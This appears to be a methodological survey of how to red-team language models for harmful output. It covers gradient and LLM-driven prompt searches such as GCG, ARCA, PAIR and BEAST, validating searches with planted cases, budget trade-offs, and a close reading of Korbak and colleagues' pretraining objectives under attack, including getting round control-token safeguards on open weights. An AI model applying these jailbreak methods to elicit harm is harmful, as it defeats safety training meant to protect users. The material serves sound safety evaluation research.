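A search for the worst prompt can miss one that elicits harm, which makes the model look safer than it is. It can also return a high score that was partly luck, which makes the model look more harmful than it is. Both errors distort comparisons between models, because the same search may work better on one model than on another.

### When a search finds nothing

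The highest elicitation probability that a search finds is only a lower bound on the highest probability among all admissible prompts. If the search finds no harmful text, the bound is zero, which adds no information because a probability can't be negative. A failed search puts no upper limit on the worst case unless it tried every admissible prompt.

A failed search may mean that the model is safe or that the search is weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to tell these explanations apart. They ran two of the gradient searches described earlier, ARCA and GBDA, on GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA. Each search could change up to 30 tokens in a harmless conversation, and it counted as successful if greedy decoding then produced a toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

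| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

ARCA's 61 percent in the next column shows that LLaMA is easier to attack than Vicuna, at least when the tokens come later. A tester who allowed changes only before the question might conclude that the two models are equally hard to attack. But we can't tell from these rates whether Vicuna resisted the attacks or the searches missed prompts that would have worked.

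Carlini and colleagues therefore built test cases for GPT-2 in which they knew that a successful prompt existed:

1. They took passages from Wikipedia and put many short token sequences in front of each one. When there were too many possible sequences, they tried a million random ones.
2. They recorded what GPT-2 wrote after each combination.
3. They kept passages that nearly always led to the same output and chose the rarest other output as the target. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama," but it may write a closing bracket if the earlier text opened one.
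4. They gave each search the target and checked whether it found any sequence that produced it.

The targets were harmless, which doesn't matter for a test of the search. ARCA solved 11.1 percent of the cases and GBDA 3.1 percent. Even with ten times as many tokens to change, ARCA solved only 30.6 percent and GBDA 9.5 percent. ARCA had done well on toxic phrases with the same model, so success on one set of targets doesn't show that a search will find rarer ones.

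About one random sequence in a million produced the target. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 prompts, and that many random tries would succeed about 23 percent of the time. With its originally published settings, ARCA would test at most 16,000 prompts for a ten-token sequence, and random search with the same budget would succeed only 1.6 percent of the time. ARCA was probably much better than chance for its budget, but still far too weak for its failures to count as evidence of safety.

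Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would make safety-trained models produce harmful text, and GCG, a stronger search, soon did this to Vicuna. In Meade and colleagues' runs, GCG raised the attack success rate against Vicuna-7B by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Much of Vicuna's apparent resistance therefore probably came from weak searches. But the later tests used different tasks, so they don't show how many of the planted cases GCG would solve.

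The same ambiguity also arose with models that were harder to attack. Meade and colleagues let GCG run for up to 24 hours, averaging about 1,730 steps instead of the usual 500. Even so, two of the three suffixes they optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat produced no harmful response to any of the 25 requests used in the search. They avoid claiming that no working suffix exists.

### How to plant known cases

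This way of testing a search comes from research on image classifiers. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) tested the attacks that had been used to evaluate 13 published defenses. For each defense, they retrained the last layer of the classifier so that every test image had a slightly altered version that the classifier would label differently, then ran the original attack on the modified classifier. For 11 of the 13 defenses, the attack failed to find these planted examples reliably.

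In one case, the attack found only 4 percent of the planted examples because a bug in the evaluation code changed the classifier's behavior during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. The defense's accuracy under attack then fell from the published 60 percent to 1 percent or less. Two years later, the same kind of test exposed another weak evaluation. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that the original attack on that image defense passed the test only 60 percent of the time.

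A tester can plant cases for a base model in several ways:

- Try a very large number of short prefixes, as Carlini and colleagues did, and use a rare output as the target. If the target is a single token, each try takes only one pass through the model.
- Generate a greedy continuation of an ordinary passage, then hide the passage and ask the search for a prompt that produces the continuation.
- Fine-tune a copy of the model to write a harmless marker sentence after a few secret phrases, and run the full search on the copy with a scorer that looks for the marker.

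The fine-tuned copy tests more of the procedure, including the scorer, but the secret phrase can act like a password that has no effect until every token is right. In that case the gradient can't guide the search toward the phrase, and failing to find it is only weak evidence that the search would miss ordinary harmful prompts. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of a test and making it easier until the attack finds nearly all the planted examples. The tester should then run a random search with about the same number of model calls, because the test was too easy if random search does almost as well.

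An evaluation must pass this test to be trusted, but passing isn't enough. Two of the 13 image evaluations passed even though they were flawed. In one, the test was so easy that random search succeeded more than 75 percent of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the researchers had aimed it at the wrong labels. The number of planted cases also matters, because a search that finds all 20 of 20 could still miss up to 14 percent of similar cases, at 95 percent confidence.

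Each model in a comparison needs its own planted cases, because an intervention might make the gradients less useful without making harmful text any less likely. A lower rate of finding planted cases would show this.

### When a search finds too much

Suppose that 200 prompts all have an elicitation probability of 0.05 and the tester samples ten continuations of each. The chance that a given prompt yields three or more harmful continuations is

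1 − (0.95^10 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 + 45 × 0.05^2 × 0.95^8) = 0.0115

The chance that at least one of the 200 prompts scores 0.3 or more is 1 − (1 − 0.0115)^200, or about 90 percent. The tester will therefore usually report a worst-prompt score at least six times the true value, even though no prompt is worse than any other. The worst-prompt score has a 19 percent chance of being 0.4 or higher.

Each prompt's measured rate is correct on average, but the tester reports the highest one, which is likely to be inflated by chance. This selection effect grows with the number of prompts tested, so a longer search can appear to find a worse prompt even when it hasn't.

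The remedy is to sample the winning prompt again and count only the new continuations. With 1,000 new samples, the measured rate in this example would be close to 5 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The whole procedure takes 3,000 model calls. Sampling all 200 prompts 1,000 times each would take 200,000 calls, and the highest measured rate would still typically be about 7 percent.

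Resampling only the top prompt can miss a bad one. If one of the 200 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.3, it has a 38 percent chance of producing fewer than three harmful continuations in ten, and another prompt will often score higher by chance. A shortlist of every prompt with at least two harmful continuations would contain about 18 prompts and include the bad one 85 percent of the time. Choosing the best prompt from the shortlist is another selection, so the tester should draw one more set of samples for the prompt that goes into the report.

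Fresh samples correct for luck but not for a scorer that makes the same mistake every time. A second scorer can show that a particular continuation wasn't harmful, but it doesn't measure how often the prompt would produce a harmful one.

### Dividing the budget between optimizing and sampling

Resampling uses part of the search budget, but it takes little compute compared with optimizing a prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, using four safety-trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. They ran five attacks on 100 harmful requests, saved the prompt from every step, and then sampled many responses to each saved prompt. From these samples, they calculated how well different splits of the budget between optimization and sampling would have worked.

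One GCG step used about as much compute as sampling 92 responses of 256 tokens each. A run of 250 steps with one response at the end therefore uses about as much compute as 245 steps with 460 responses. Most published attacks generate only one response, usually with greedy decoding.

At equal compute, adding samples raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points. The most efficient split of compute used 100 to 200 samples and sometimes matched the harm caused by the usual approach with only a hundredth of the compute. Whether the samples came at the end or throughout the run made little difference.

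Of the prompt optimization methods, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR (in which a language model rewrites the prompt) consistently produced better prompts as they ran. But GCG mainly reduced refusals. On most models, it barely changed the share of non-refusal responses that were harmful.

This last finding makes it hard to apply the results to base models, which have few refusals to remove. On a base model, optimization has to make the harmful text itself more likely, so optimization could be more or less useful than it was here. A tester can find out by saving prompts from several points in a run and sampling perhaps 50 continuations of each. If the prompts stop improving after 20 steps, the remaining compute is better used on more samples or a new starting point.

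Sampling alone also has limits. With no optimized suffix, 1,000 samples per request drew at least one harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B for about 65 percent of requests. Beyer and colleagues reached 84 percent with 50 samples after optimizing a suffix with a version of GCG that makes the first token of the response as unpredictable as possible, but the 250 optimization steps meant this took more than 20 times as much compute.

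How to divide the budget also depends on what the tester wants to measure. Beyer and colleagues counted a request as a success if any response to it was harmful, which is reasonable for someone who needs only one harmful text. A worst-prompt score requires the rate of harmful responses, so the tester has to keep enough of the budget to estimate it.

Drawing more samples also makes it more likely that the judge model will wrongly mark at least one as harmful. Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 responses that the judge had marked as harmful. The checkers agreed with the judge on 59 percent of the greedy responses, and on 54 percent of the cases where only one of many sampled responses had been marked. The paper concludes that sampling still helps after correcting for these errors. But its corrected figures for single responses are only about 20 percent lower than the originals, when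 a precision of 59 percent should lower them by 41 percent. The correction for many samples also seems to assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, although a judge that misclassifies one response to a prompt will probably misclassify similar ones.

### Comparing models fairly

A fair comparison gives every model the same number of chances to fail. The main example of an unfair comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier claim that a method called Generation Exploitation beats GCG, with a success rate of 89 percent against 31. For each request, Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses under various decoding settings and kept the one that a scorer rated most harmful, while GCG got one response. If each response had only a 1 percent chance of being harmful, 392 tries would produce at least one harmful response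 98 percent of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88 percent on this model with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge. Any search should therefore have to beat plain resampling with the same number of model calls. For a base model, the comparison should include samples from new random prompts as well as repeated samples from old ones.

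Even with equal budgets, the ranking of two models can depend on the size of the budget and the type of search. Beyer and colleagues' results for two of their models show both effects.

| Search | Gemma 3 1B, one sample | Llama 3.1 8B, one sample | Gemma 3 1B, 50 samples | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 25% | 32% | 73% | 65% |
| BEAST, a beam search over suffixes | 9% | 21% | 27% | 52% |
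| PAIR | 18% | 12% | 44% | 36% |

Under GCG, Gemma looks safer with one sample but less safe with 50. Under BEAST it looks safer with both 1 and 50 samples, and under PAIR with neither. Plotting the score against the budget would show where the models' ranking changes, which a single score would not. It would also show whether the search was still improving the score when it stopped. If it was, the final value mostly reflects when the budget ran out.

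An equal budget can mean equal steps or equal compute. Attacking a 1-billion-parameter model takes about an eighth as much compute per token as attacking an 8-billion-parameter model, so equal compute would allow many more steps on the smaller model. Beyer and colleagues avoided this by dividing compute by the number of parameters. That makes sense for comparing how the models behave, but someone worried about real attackers may care about total compute. The choice makes no difference when the models have the same size and architecture, as they usually do in tests of pretraining interventions.

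Prompts optimized against one model transfer unevenly to others, so each model needs its own search. Using the same prompt distribution for every model is suited instead to estimating how often a behavior occurs, as in Eshra and colleagues' comparisons.

A search needs to be run several times with different random seeds because its outcome can vary widely. If a search succeeds in one run out of three, a tester who runs it once on each of two identical models will see a difference 44 percent of the time. With five runs per model, the chance that every run on a given model fails drops to 13 percent. The report should give every run's result, since the best of five runs is a maximum too and isn't comparable with a single run on another model.

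Tuning can bias a comparison unnoticed. A tester might spend a week adjusting the suffix length, target texts and other settings on a conventionally pretrained model, then use the same settings on a model trained on filtered data. The filtered model could look safer only because the settings don't suit it. Both models should get the same amount of tuning, and model calls made during tuning should count toward the search budget.

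The scorer can favor one model as well. If α is the true rate of harm, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

(share of harmful texts caught) × α + (share of harmless texts wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

In the paper's example, two models are both harmful half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of errors on the two models, so the average measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. False alarms matter even more when harm is rare. Suppose two base models each write harmful text once in 1,000 continuations, and the scorer catches 80 percent of it. If the scorer wrongly flags 1 percent of one model's harmless text and 2 percent of the other's, the measured rates will be about 1.1 and 2.1 percent. A model trained on text that explains dangers could easily cause more false alarms than one trained on little text about them. People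 should therefore check a sample of continuations from each model separately.

Finally, a model can score low on harm because it writes badly. In Beyer and colleagues' tests without a suffix, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B peaked near temperature 1 and fell sharply at higher temperatures, as the responses became incoherent. A base model weakened by its pretraining data may have the same problem at ordinary temperatures. Suppose one model writes 90 coherent continuations out of 100, 20 of them harmful, and another writes 45 coherent continuations out of 100, 10 of them harmful. The second model produces half as many harmful continuations, but about 22 percent of each model's coherent continuations are harmful.

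The tester can also run the same search with harmless targets, such as recipes. If a model is much harder to steer toward harmful targets than toward harmless ones of similar length and initial probability, it is probably safer. If both are equally hard to reach, a low harm score probably reflects a weak model or a weak search.

### What a report must state

- The exact model, the rules for admissible prompts, and the decoding settings.
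- The definition of harm, the scorer and its threshold, and how often human readers agreed with it for each model.
- The full search budget, including model calls, gradient steps, tuning and abandoned runs.
- Whether a success means one harmful continuation or at least one out of n, and the value of n.
- The number of seeds and the result of each run, with the score at several budgets.
- The winning prompt's elicitation probability from fresh samples, with their number and a margin of error.
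- The share of planted cases that the search found, and how random search did with the same number of calls.
- How coherent each model's continuations were, and how the search did on harmless targets.

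## A worked comparison of pretraining objectives under red-teaming

In an early controlled comparison, Korbak and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models from scratch with six objectives and ran the same adversarial search on each model. The models shared an architecture and a training budget, so most of their differences should come from the objectives. The comparison is small enough to work through in full, including the cases where one model does better on the average prompt and another does better on the worst prompt.

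Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For the toxicity and personal data tasks, the tokens came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other text. A third task used 1.5 million Python files and tested whether the model's code followed PEP8, the usual style guide for Python. PEP8 violations aren't dangerous, but a program can count them.

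Automatic scorers rated every sentence or line of the training text, using the toxicity and personal-data scores described earlier and, for code, style violations per character. The researchers evaluated the finished models with the same scorers, so a model could do well partly by avoiding only the text that its scorer recognizes. A second scorer would have helped to rule this out.

### The six objectives

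The reward R of a sentence or line is the negative of its harm score, so the best possible value is 0.

- Standard training maximizes log p(text), as described at the beginning.
- Filtering does the same after discarding documents whose average reward is below a threshold. It kept the best 25 percent, so the model saw each remaining document about four times.
- Conditional training maximizes log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …), where each x is a sentence or line and each c is a marker for "acceptable" or "unacceptable."
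- Unlikelihood training maximizes log p for the tokens of acceptable sentences and α × log(1 − p) for the tokens of unacceptable ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-probability of each sentence by exp(R/β).
- Advantage-weighted regression uses exp((R − V)/β) instead, where V is the reward that the model predicts at that token.

With conditional training, the model still learns from harmful text, but it learns to expect that text after a different marker from the one for acceptable text. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) presents this as conditioning in the Bayesian sense. The model learns the distribution of internet text given a marker, and the user then samples from the distribution given "acceptable."

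Unlikelihood training penalizes harmful text directly, but not very precisely. The penalty −log(1 − p) is 2.3 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01, so within an abusive sentence it falls mainly on the predictable words, which may not be the abusive ones. The toxicity cutoff was also very low, at a probability of about 0.0008, so the objective probably penalized many harmless sentences.

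The two weighted objectives lowered the harm scores only slightly, and their settings may explain why. For toxicity, reward-weighted regression used a β of 1, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still counted 37 percent as much as a clean one. For personal data, β was 10, so a sentence with one personal item every 20 characters had a weight of exp(−0.005), or 0.995, almost the same as its weight of 1 in standard training.

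### Scores without a prompt

Korbak and colleagues first drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a 13-fold difference. They found drops of similar size in the tail of the scores, including the expected maximum over 25 samples, though this tail covers continuations rather than prompts.

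To check what the models had lost, the researchers fine-tuned them on eight language-understanding tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark. Korbak and colleagues report these average scores for the toxicity models:

| Objective | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 |
| Filtering | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 |
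| No pretraining | 53.4 |

Conditional training reduced performance only slightly on this measure. Unlikelihood training reduced it by 3.3 points, about 18 percent of the gain from standard pretraining. It also led to very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

The two weighted objectives may have scored low partly because their toxicity models trained with batches 16 times as large as the others', and so made a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens. On personal data, where the batch sizes were equal, the two objectives scored 70.1 and 72.7.

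### The red-teaming loop

The search was a version of stochastic few-shot generation, with InstructGPT, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, as the red-team model. The pool of prompts started with especially challenging ones from Gehman and colleagues' dataset for toxicity, and with handwritten ones for the other two tasks. Each round had three steps:

1. Sample 512 continuations of every new prompt, each 10 to 64 tokens long, and give the prompt their average harm score u.
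2. Draw four prompts from the pool, with weights proportional to exp(u/β). This β is a separate setting from the one in the training objectives.
3. Show the four prompts to InstructGPT as examples, ask for another that is likely to draw out the same harm, and add 20 such prompts to the pool.

Korbak and colleagues ran ten trials for each model and task. Each trial ran the loop for ten rounds, producing 200 new prompts and requiring 102,400 continuations, plus those for the starting pool. They tracked four metrics, in which the "best" prompt is the one with the most harmful continuations.

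| Metric | Prompts included | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pool average | The starting prompts and all prompts added so far | How harmful the continuations are across the whole search |
| Round average | The 20 prompts from one round | Whether the red-team model is writing better attacks |
| Best in pool | The starting prompts and all prompts added so far | The worst-prompt score |
| Best in round | The 20 prompts from one round | Whether the latest round produced a strong attack |

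The paper's main robustness claims are based on the pool average. By that metric, conditional training and filtering ended with the lowest scores overall, and conditional training beat standard training by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal data. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity and the least robust on personal data.

A pool average doesn't measure the average harm rate on ordinary prompts or the worst case. If one prompt in a pool of 200 scores 0.96 and the others score 0.10, the average is 0.104. A pool in which every prompt scores 0.104 would look just as safe. The starting prompts also stay in the average until the end, so it is slow to reflect what the search has found.

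### The worst prompts listed

Korbak and colleagues also list some of the strongest prompts from the search. The table gives the average continuation score for the top three prompts in each list.

| Task and unit | Standard | Conditional | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (probability) | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.15 | 0.008, 0.008, 0.008 |
| Personal data (items per character) | 0.036, 0.022, 0.020 | 0.058, 0.058, 0.054 | Not listed |
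| Code style (violations per character) | 0.41, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.37, 0.34 | Not listed |

For toxicity, conditional training looks better than standard training both without a prompt and with the strongest prompt, but the gap shrinks from 13-fold to 6-fold. The prompt multiplied the standard model's score by 68 and the conditional model's by 145. Someone who knew only the averages would therefore underestimate how much an adversary gains against the conditional model.

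Some of this narrowing occurs because a toxicity probability can't exceed 1 and the standard model had almost reached that limit. If we compare odds instead (each score divided by 1 minus the score), the gap grows from 13-fold to 126-fold. Reporting both scores is safer than summarizing the comparison with one ratio.

Sampling luck can't explain the gap. With 512 continuations, the margin of error on a score of 0.16 is at most about 0.03, so the selection effect is small here. A score of 0.16 could mean that 16 percent of the continuations were certainly toxic or that all of them were mildly suspicious, so it isn't an elicitation probability.

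Even on the strongest prompts listed, the unlikelihood-trained model's continuations scored lower than the text the standard model produced with no prompt. But this model had also lost some of its language ability, so we would need to know how coherent its continuations were before calling it the safest of the three.

### Abusive prompts and abusive continuations

The three strongest prompts against the standard model were short strings of profanity. Those against the conditional model were also abusive, and two ended where an insult would naturally come next. The search did not limit the toxicity of its prompts, so it was subject to the echo problem.

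The researchers scored only the continuations for toxicity, not the prompts. The 0.96 therefore shows that the standard model almost always responds to abusive prompts with abuse, and the 0.16 shows that conditional training makes this much less common. This is useful for a chatbot that will meet angry users. The result doesn't show whether a harmless prompt could lead either model to write abuse. A search with a strict limit on prompt toxicity could test this.

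### Why the order reverses for personal data and code

On the other two tasks, the conditional model has the highest listed score. This could mean that conditional training lowers the average score but makes the worst case worse, though the prompts suggest a less worrying explanation.

Each of the three personal-data prompts for the conditional model is a list of five placeholder email addresses, numbered in order. A score of 0.058 is one item per 17 characters, which is about what a model would get by continuing the list to the end. The scorer counts each address as personal data, although an invented placeholder reveals nothing about anyone. The strongest prompts against the standard model are two short labels and a number formatted like a US Social Security number.

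The standard model would probably continue the list of addresses too. If so, its worst-prompt score is too low because the search never found that prompt. Sampling 512 continuations from each model for each of the other's three listed prompts, a total of 3,072 per task, would settle this.

The reversal for code depends on a single prompt, since the conditional model's second and third scores are close to the standard model's. That prompt is a line of ten short assignments joined by semicolons, with no spaces. Code style was the only task where the researchers scored the prompt together with the continuation. At 0.71 violations per character, each four-character assignment accounts for about three violations. The prompt alone has roughly that many per assignment, because it lacks spaces around the equals signs and after the semicolons and puts several statements on one line. The model presumably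 continued in the same style, since clean code would have diluted the score, but the score still depends heavily on what the red-team model wrote.

The list of prompts is also a poor basis for ranking the models. Korbak and colleagues present the prompts as examples, while their plot of the best prompt in the pool shows the highest score averaged over ten trials. Suppose one model reaches 0.71 in one trial and 0.36 in the other nine, and another reaches 0.41 in every trial. The first has the higher single score but the lower average, 0.395. A ranking should therefore use the averaged plot, with the individual trials shown beside it. The listed scores are more useful for choosing which prompts to test on every model.

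### Unequal pressure from the same search

The search used the same number of rounds, prompts and continuations for every model, but it favored high-scoring prompts more strongly for some models than for others. For toxicity, β was 0.1 throughout. Against the standard model, a prompt that scored 0.96 was therefore e^9.6, or about 15,000, times as likely to serve as an example as a prompt that scored zero. Against the conditional model, a prompt that scored 0.16 was only five times as likely as one that scored zero. Against the unlikelihood model, a prompt that scored 0.008 was 8 percent more likely than one that scored zero.

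The loop therefore favored its most successful examples against the standard model but chose examples almost at random against the unlikelihood model. This may explain some of the difference in their worst-prompt scores. A weak search can't explain all of it, because the researchers found that the unlikelihood model's toxicity also stayed low on a fixed set of challenging prompts. Choosing examples by rank rather than by raw score would have made the selection equally strong for every model.

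For personal data and code, β was 0.001, so selection very strongly favored the top prompts. The standard model's top personal-data prompt, at 0.036, was over a million times as likely to be used as an example as the next one, at 0.022. Such a search can quickly narrow to copies of one idea, which may be why the list of placeholder addresses became dominant.

Korbak and colleagues also chose the number of examples and the number of new prompts per round to maximize the standard model's harm scores. Tuning these settings on the conditional model might have led to prompts that drew higher harm scores from it, so the published comparison may overstate the conditional model's advantage on toxicity.

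The search budget was also small, at 200 prompts per trial compared with the 256,000 that GCG tests in a standard run. The search didn't use gradients either, although the researchers had the weights. Scores for every model trained with feedback were still rising after ten rounds, so we can't assume that the gaps between models would stay the same with more rounds.

### The question of control tokens

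During the search, the researchers always put the "acceptable" marker before the conditional model's prompt. They set the probability of the "unacceptable" marker to zero during generation and did not instruct the red-team model to write either marker. These rules suit a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls its input. They are also consistent with the ban on control tokens recommended earlier, which prevents a search from succeeding just by asking for harmful text.

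Anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the rules and start with the other marker instead of the "acceptable" one. In the discussion under their LessWrong summary, Korbak and colleagues said they had tried this and the models tended to write toxic text, but they gave no rate. They added that only about the safest 5 percent of sentences had received the "acceptable" marker, so much of the text given the other marker was harmless.

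If the safest 5 percent of sentences contain almost no toxicity, the remaining 95 percent are on average roughly 1.05 times as toxic as the whole corpus. A model that had learned the markers perfectly would then lose the benefit of the training after the "unacceptable" marker, but it would be only slightly more toxic than a standard model is without a marker. If a developer reserved that marker for the worst 1 percent of sentences, it would be far more dangerous, because those sentences would be much more toxic on average.

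A commenter suggested deleting the "unacceptable" marker from the model before release, and the researchers replied that one could also block the corresponding direction in the model's internal activations. Neither reported a test. Deleting the marker would also leave another way around the training, which is to use a prompt with no marker. The researchers had left a random 1 percent of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability, and those sentences were as toxic as the corpus as a whole. The conditional model may therefore continue an unmarked prompt much as a standard model would.

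For a model with public weights, a tester should run the search separately with the "acceptable" marker, with no marker and with the "unacceptable" marker. The 0.16 score covers only the "acceptable" marker. Filtering and unlikelihood training don't add a marker that a user could change, an advantage that the published scores don't measure.

### Starting early or fine-tuning later

Developers usually pretrain on ordinary text and correct the model afterward. To compare this with using feedback from the start, Korbak and colleagues switched standard models to the feedback objectives after 50 or 90 percent of pretraining, for the remaining 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. Every model was trained on the same total amount of text.

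| When conditional training began | Personal-data score without a prompt |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0013 |
| After 50 percent of the tokens | 0.0018 |
| After 90 percent of the tokens | 0.0023 |

The paper describes early training as two to three times as effective as fine-tuning on the last tenth, but these figures give a ratio of 1.8. (It also gives the length of that fine-tuning as 3.3 billion tokens at one point, evidently a slip for 330 million.)

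The difference was larger under red-teaming. On personal data, the search took ten rounds to bring the model trained with feedback throughout to the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one round. Training with feedback throughout always beat using it only for the last 330 million tokens, and usually beat using it for the last 1.6 billion. This comparison again used the pool average, so it doesn't measure how the models compare on their worst prompts.

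The models that started late were also at a disadvantage because their vocabulary had no markers until fine-tuning began. Adding the markers reduced both safety and ability, and the drop was still visible over the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shortest fine-tuning run. This drop has little to do with unlearning undesirable behavior. A fairer test would put neutral markers in the text from the beginning and give them meaning only later.

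The researchers' explanation, the Fresh Start Hypothesis, is that a model learns good behavior more easily than it forgets bad behavior, but they acknowledge that they have no strong evidence for it. They also tried reinforcement learning as the late correction but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't compare early feedback with a well-tuned version of the reinforcement learning used for chatbots.

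Other work has found that larger models forget their training data less readily, which could make an early start more valuable for them. But when a reader asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues said they weren't sure. They considered the steady improvement with more training data only weak evidence that the results would hold.

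## What worst-case tests show about recent pretraining interventions

Korbak and colleagues ran the same search on small base models that differed mainly in their pretraining objective. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 tested larger models and newer interventions, but most compared their base models only on fixed prompts and used their strongest attacks only after further training. An attack on an instruction-tuned model tests its pretraining and post-training together, so the results can't be used to rank the base models.

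Two of the six studies use interventions not yet discussed. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the pretraining data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short safety judgments into the pretraining data.

| Study | Parameters | Change to pretraining | Strongest attack | Stage attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | Adds text from an abusive forum | GCG | Base, with and without steering |
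| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Filtering, rephrasing, refusals, moral education and tagging | Fixed harmful prompts, also after harmless finetuning | Base and later stages |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | The same interventions, started at different times | GCG | Almost certainly instruction-tuned |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | 1.7 billion in the main test | Safety judgments after every segment of text | GCG, prefilled answers and finetuning | Instruction-tuned |
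| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Filters out text on dangerous biology | Finetuning on up to 300 million tokens | Base |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion | Adds text about well-behaved AI systems | Fixed scenario questions | Base and post-trained |

### Toxic data and steering

Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model, on clean web text and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent. They expected the added text to make the base model more toxic but also easier to correct.

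Their reasoning starts from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activations. If it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

max over all other concepts j of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. If a model trained on clean text has a similarly entangled representation of toxicity, suppressing toxicity will disturb unrelated concepts too.

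To test this, they steered the models by shifting the output of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during generation. They also tried asking for respectful text in the prompt. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a method damages the model's general ability.

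| Training data and control | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no control | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, no control | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, request in the prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, request in the prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
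| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With no control, the model trained on clean data is less toxic. With a polite request, the model trained on toxic data becomes the less toxic one on both sets of prompts. Steering also reverses the order, and by a much larger margin than the request does on ToxiGen, but not on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering gives the best evidence for the hypothesis because it degrades both models about equally. Strong steering degrades the toxic-data model much more, so it is fairer to compare that model under medium steering with the clean-data model under strong steering. Their losses are then nearly equal, and the toxic-data model is still less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

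All these scores are averages over fixed prompts. The researchers then used GCG to attack the two models on 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Training data | GCG success, no steering | GCG success, strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% toxic | 82% | 38.5% |

Without steering, the models differed by 8 to 15 points in sampled toxicity but by only 2 points in attack success rate, which is half a standard error. Ranking these models by average toxicity therefore gives almost no information about how they rank under GCG. Both success rates are also high, which limits how large a difference could appear.

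Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that toxic pretraining can harden a model against attack, because the toxic-data model had the lowest rate under strong steering. If we treat the two sets of 200 results as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200) = 0.049

The gap of 7.5 percentage points is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least this much about 13 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval runs from 2 points in favor of the clean model to 17 points in favor of the other. A tester would need about 680 requests per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

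The two sets may not be independent, because both models probably faced the same requests. In that case, the uncertainty depends on how many requests succeeded against only one model. If 35 succeeded only against the clean model and 20 only against the toxic-data model, the gap would still be 7.5 points, but it would be two standard errors. Publishing the outcome of each request would let readers calculate the actual standard error.

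Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret. Under strong steering, the losses correspond to perplexities on ordinary text of about 18 for the clean model and 25 for the toxic-data model. Some attacks on the toxic-data model may have failed because it wrote less coherent text.

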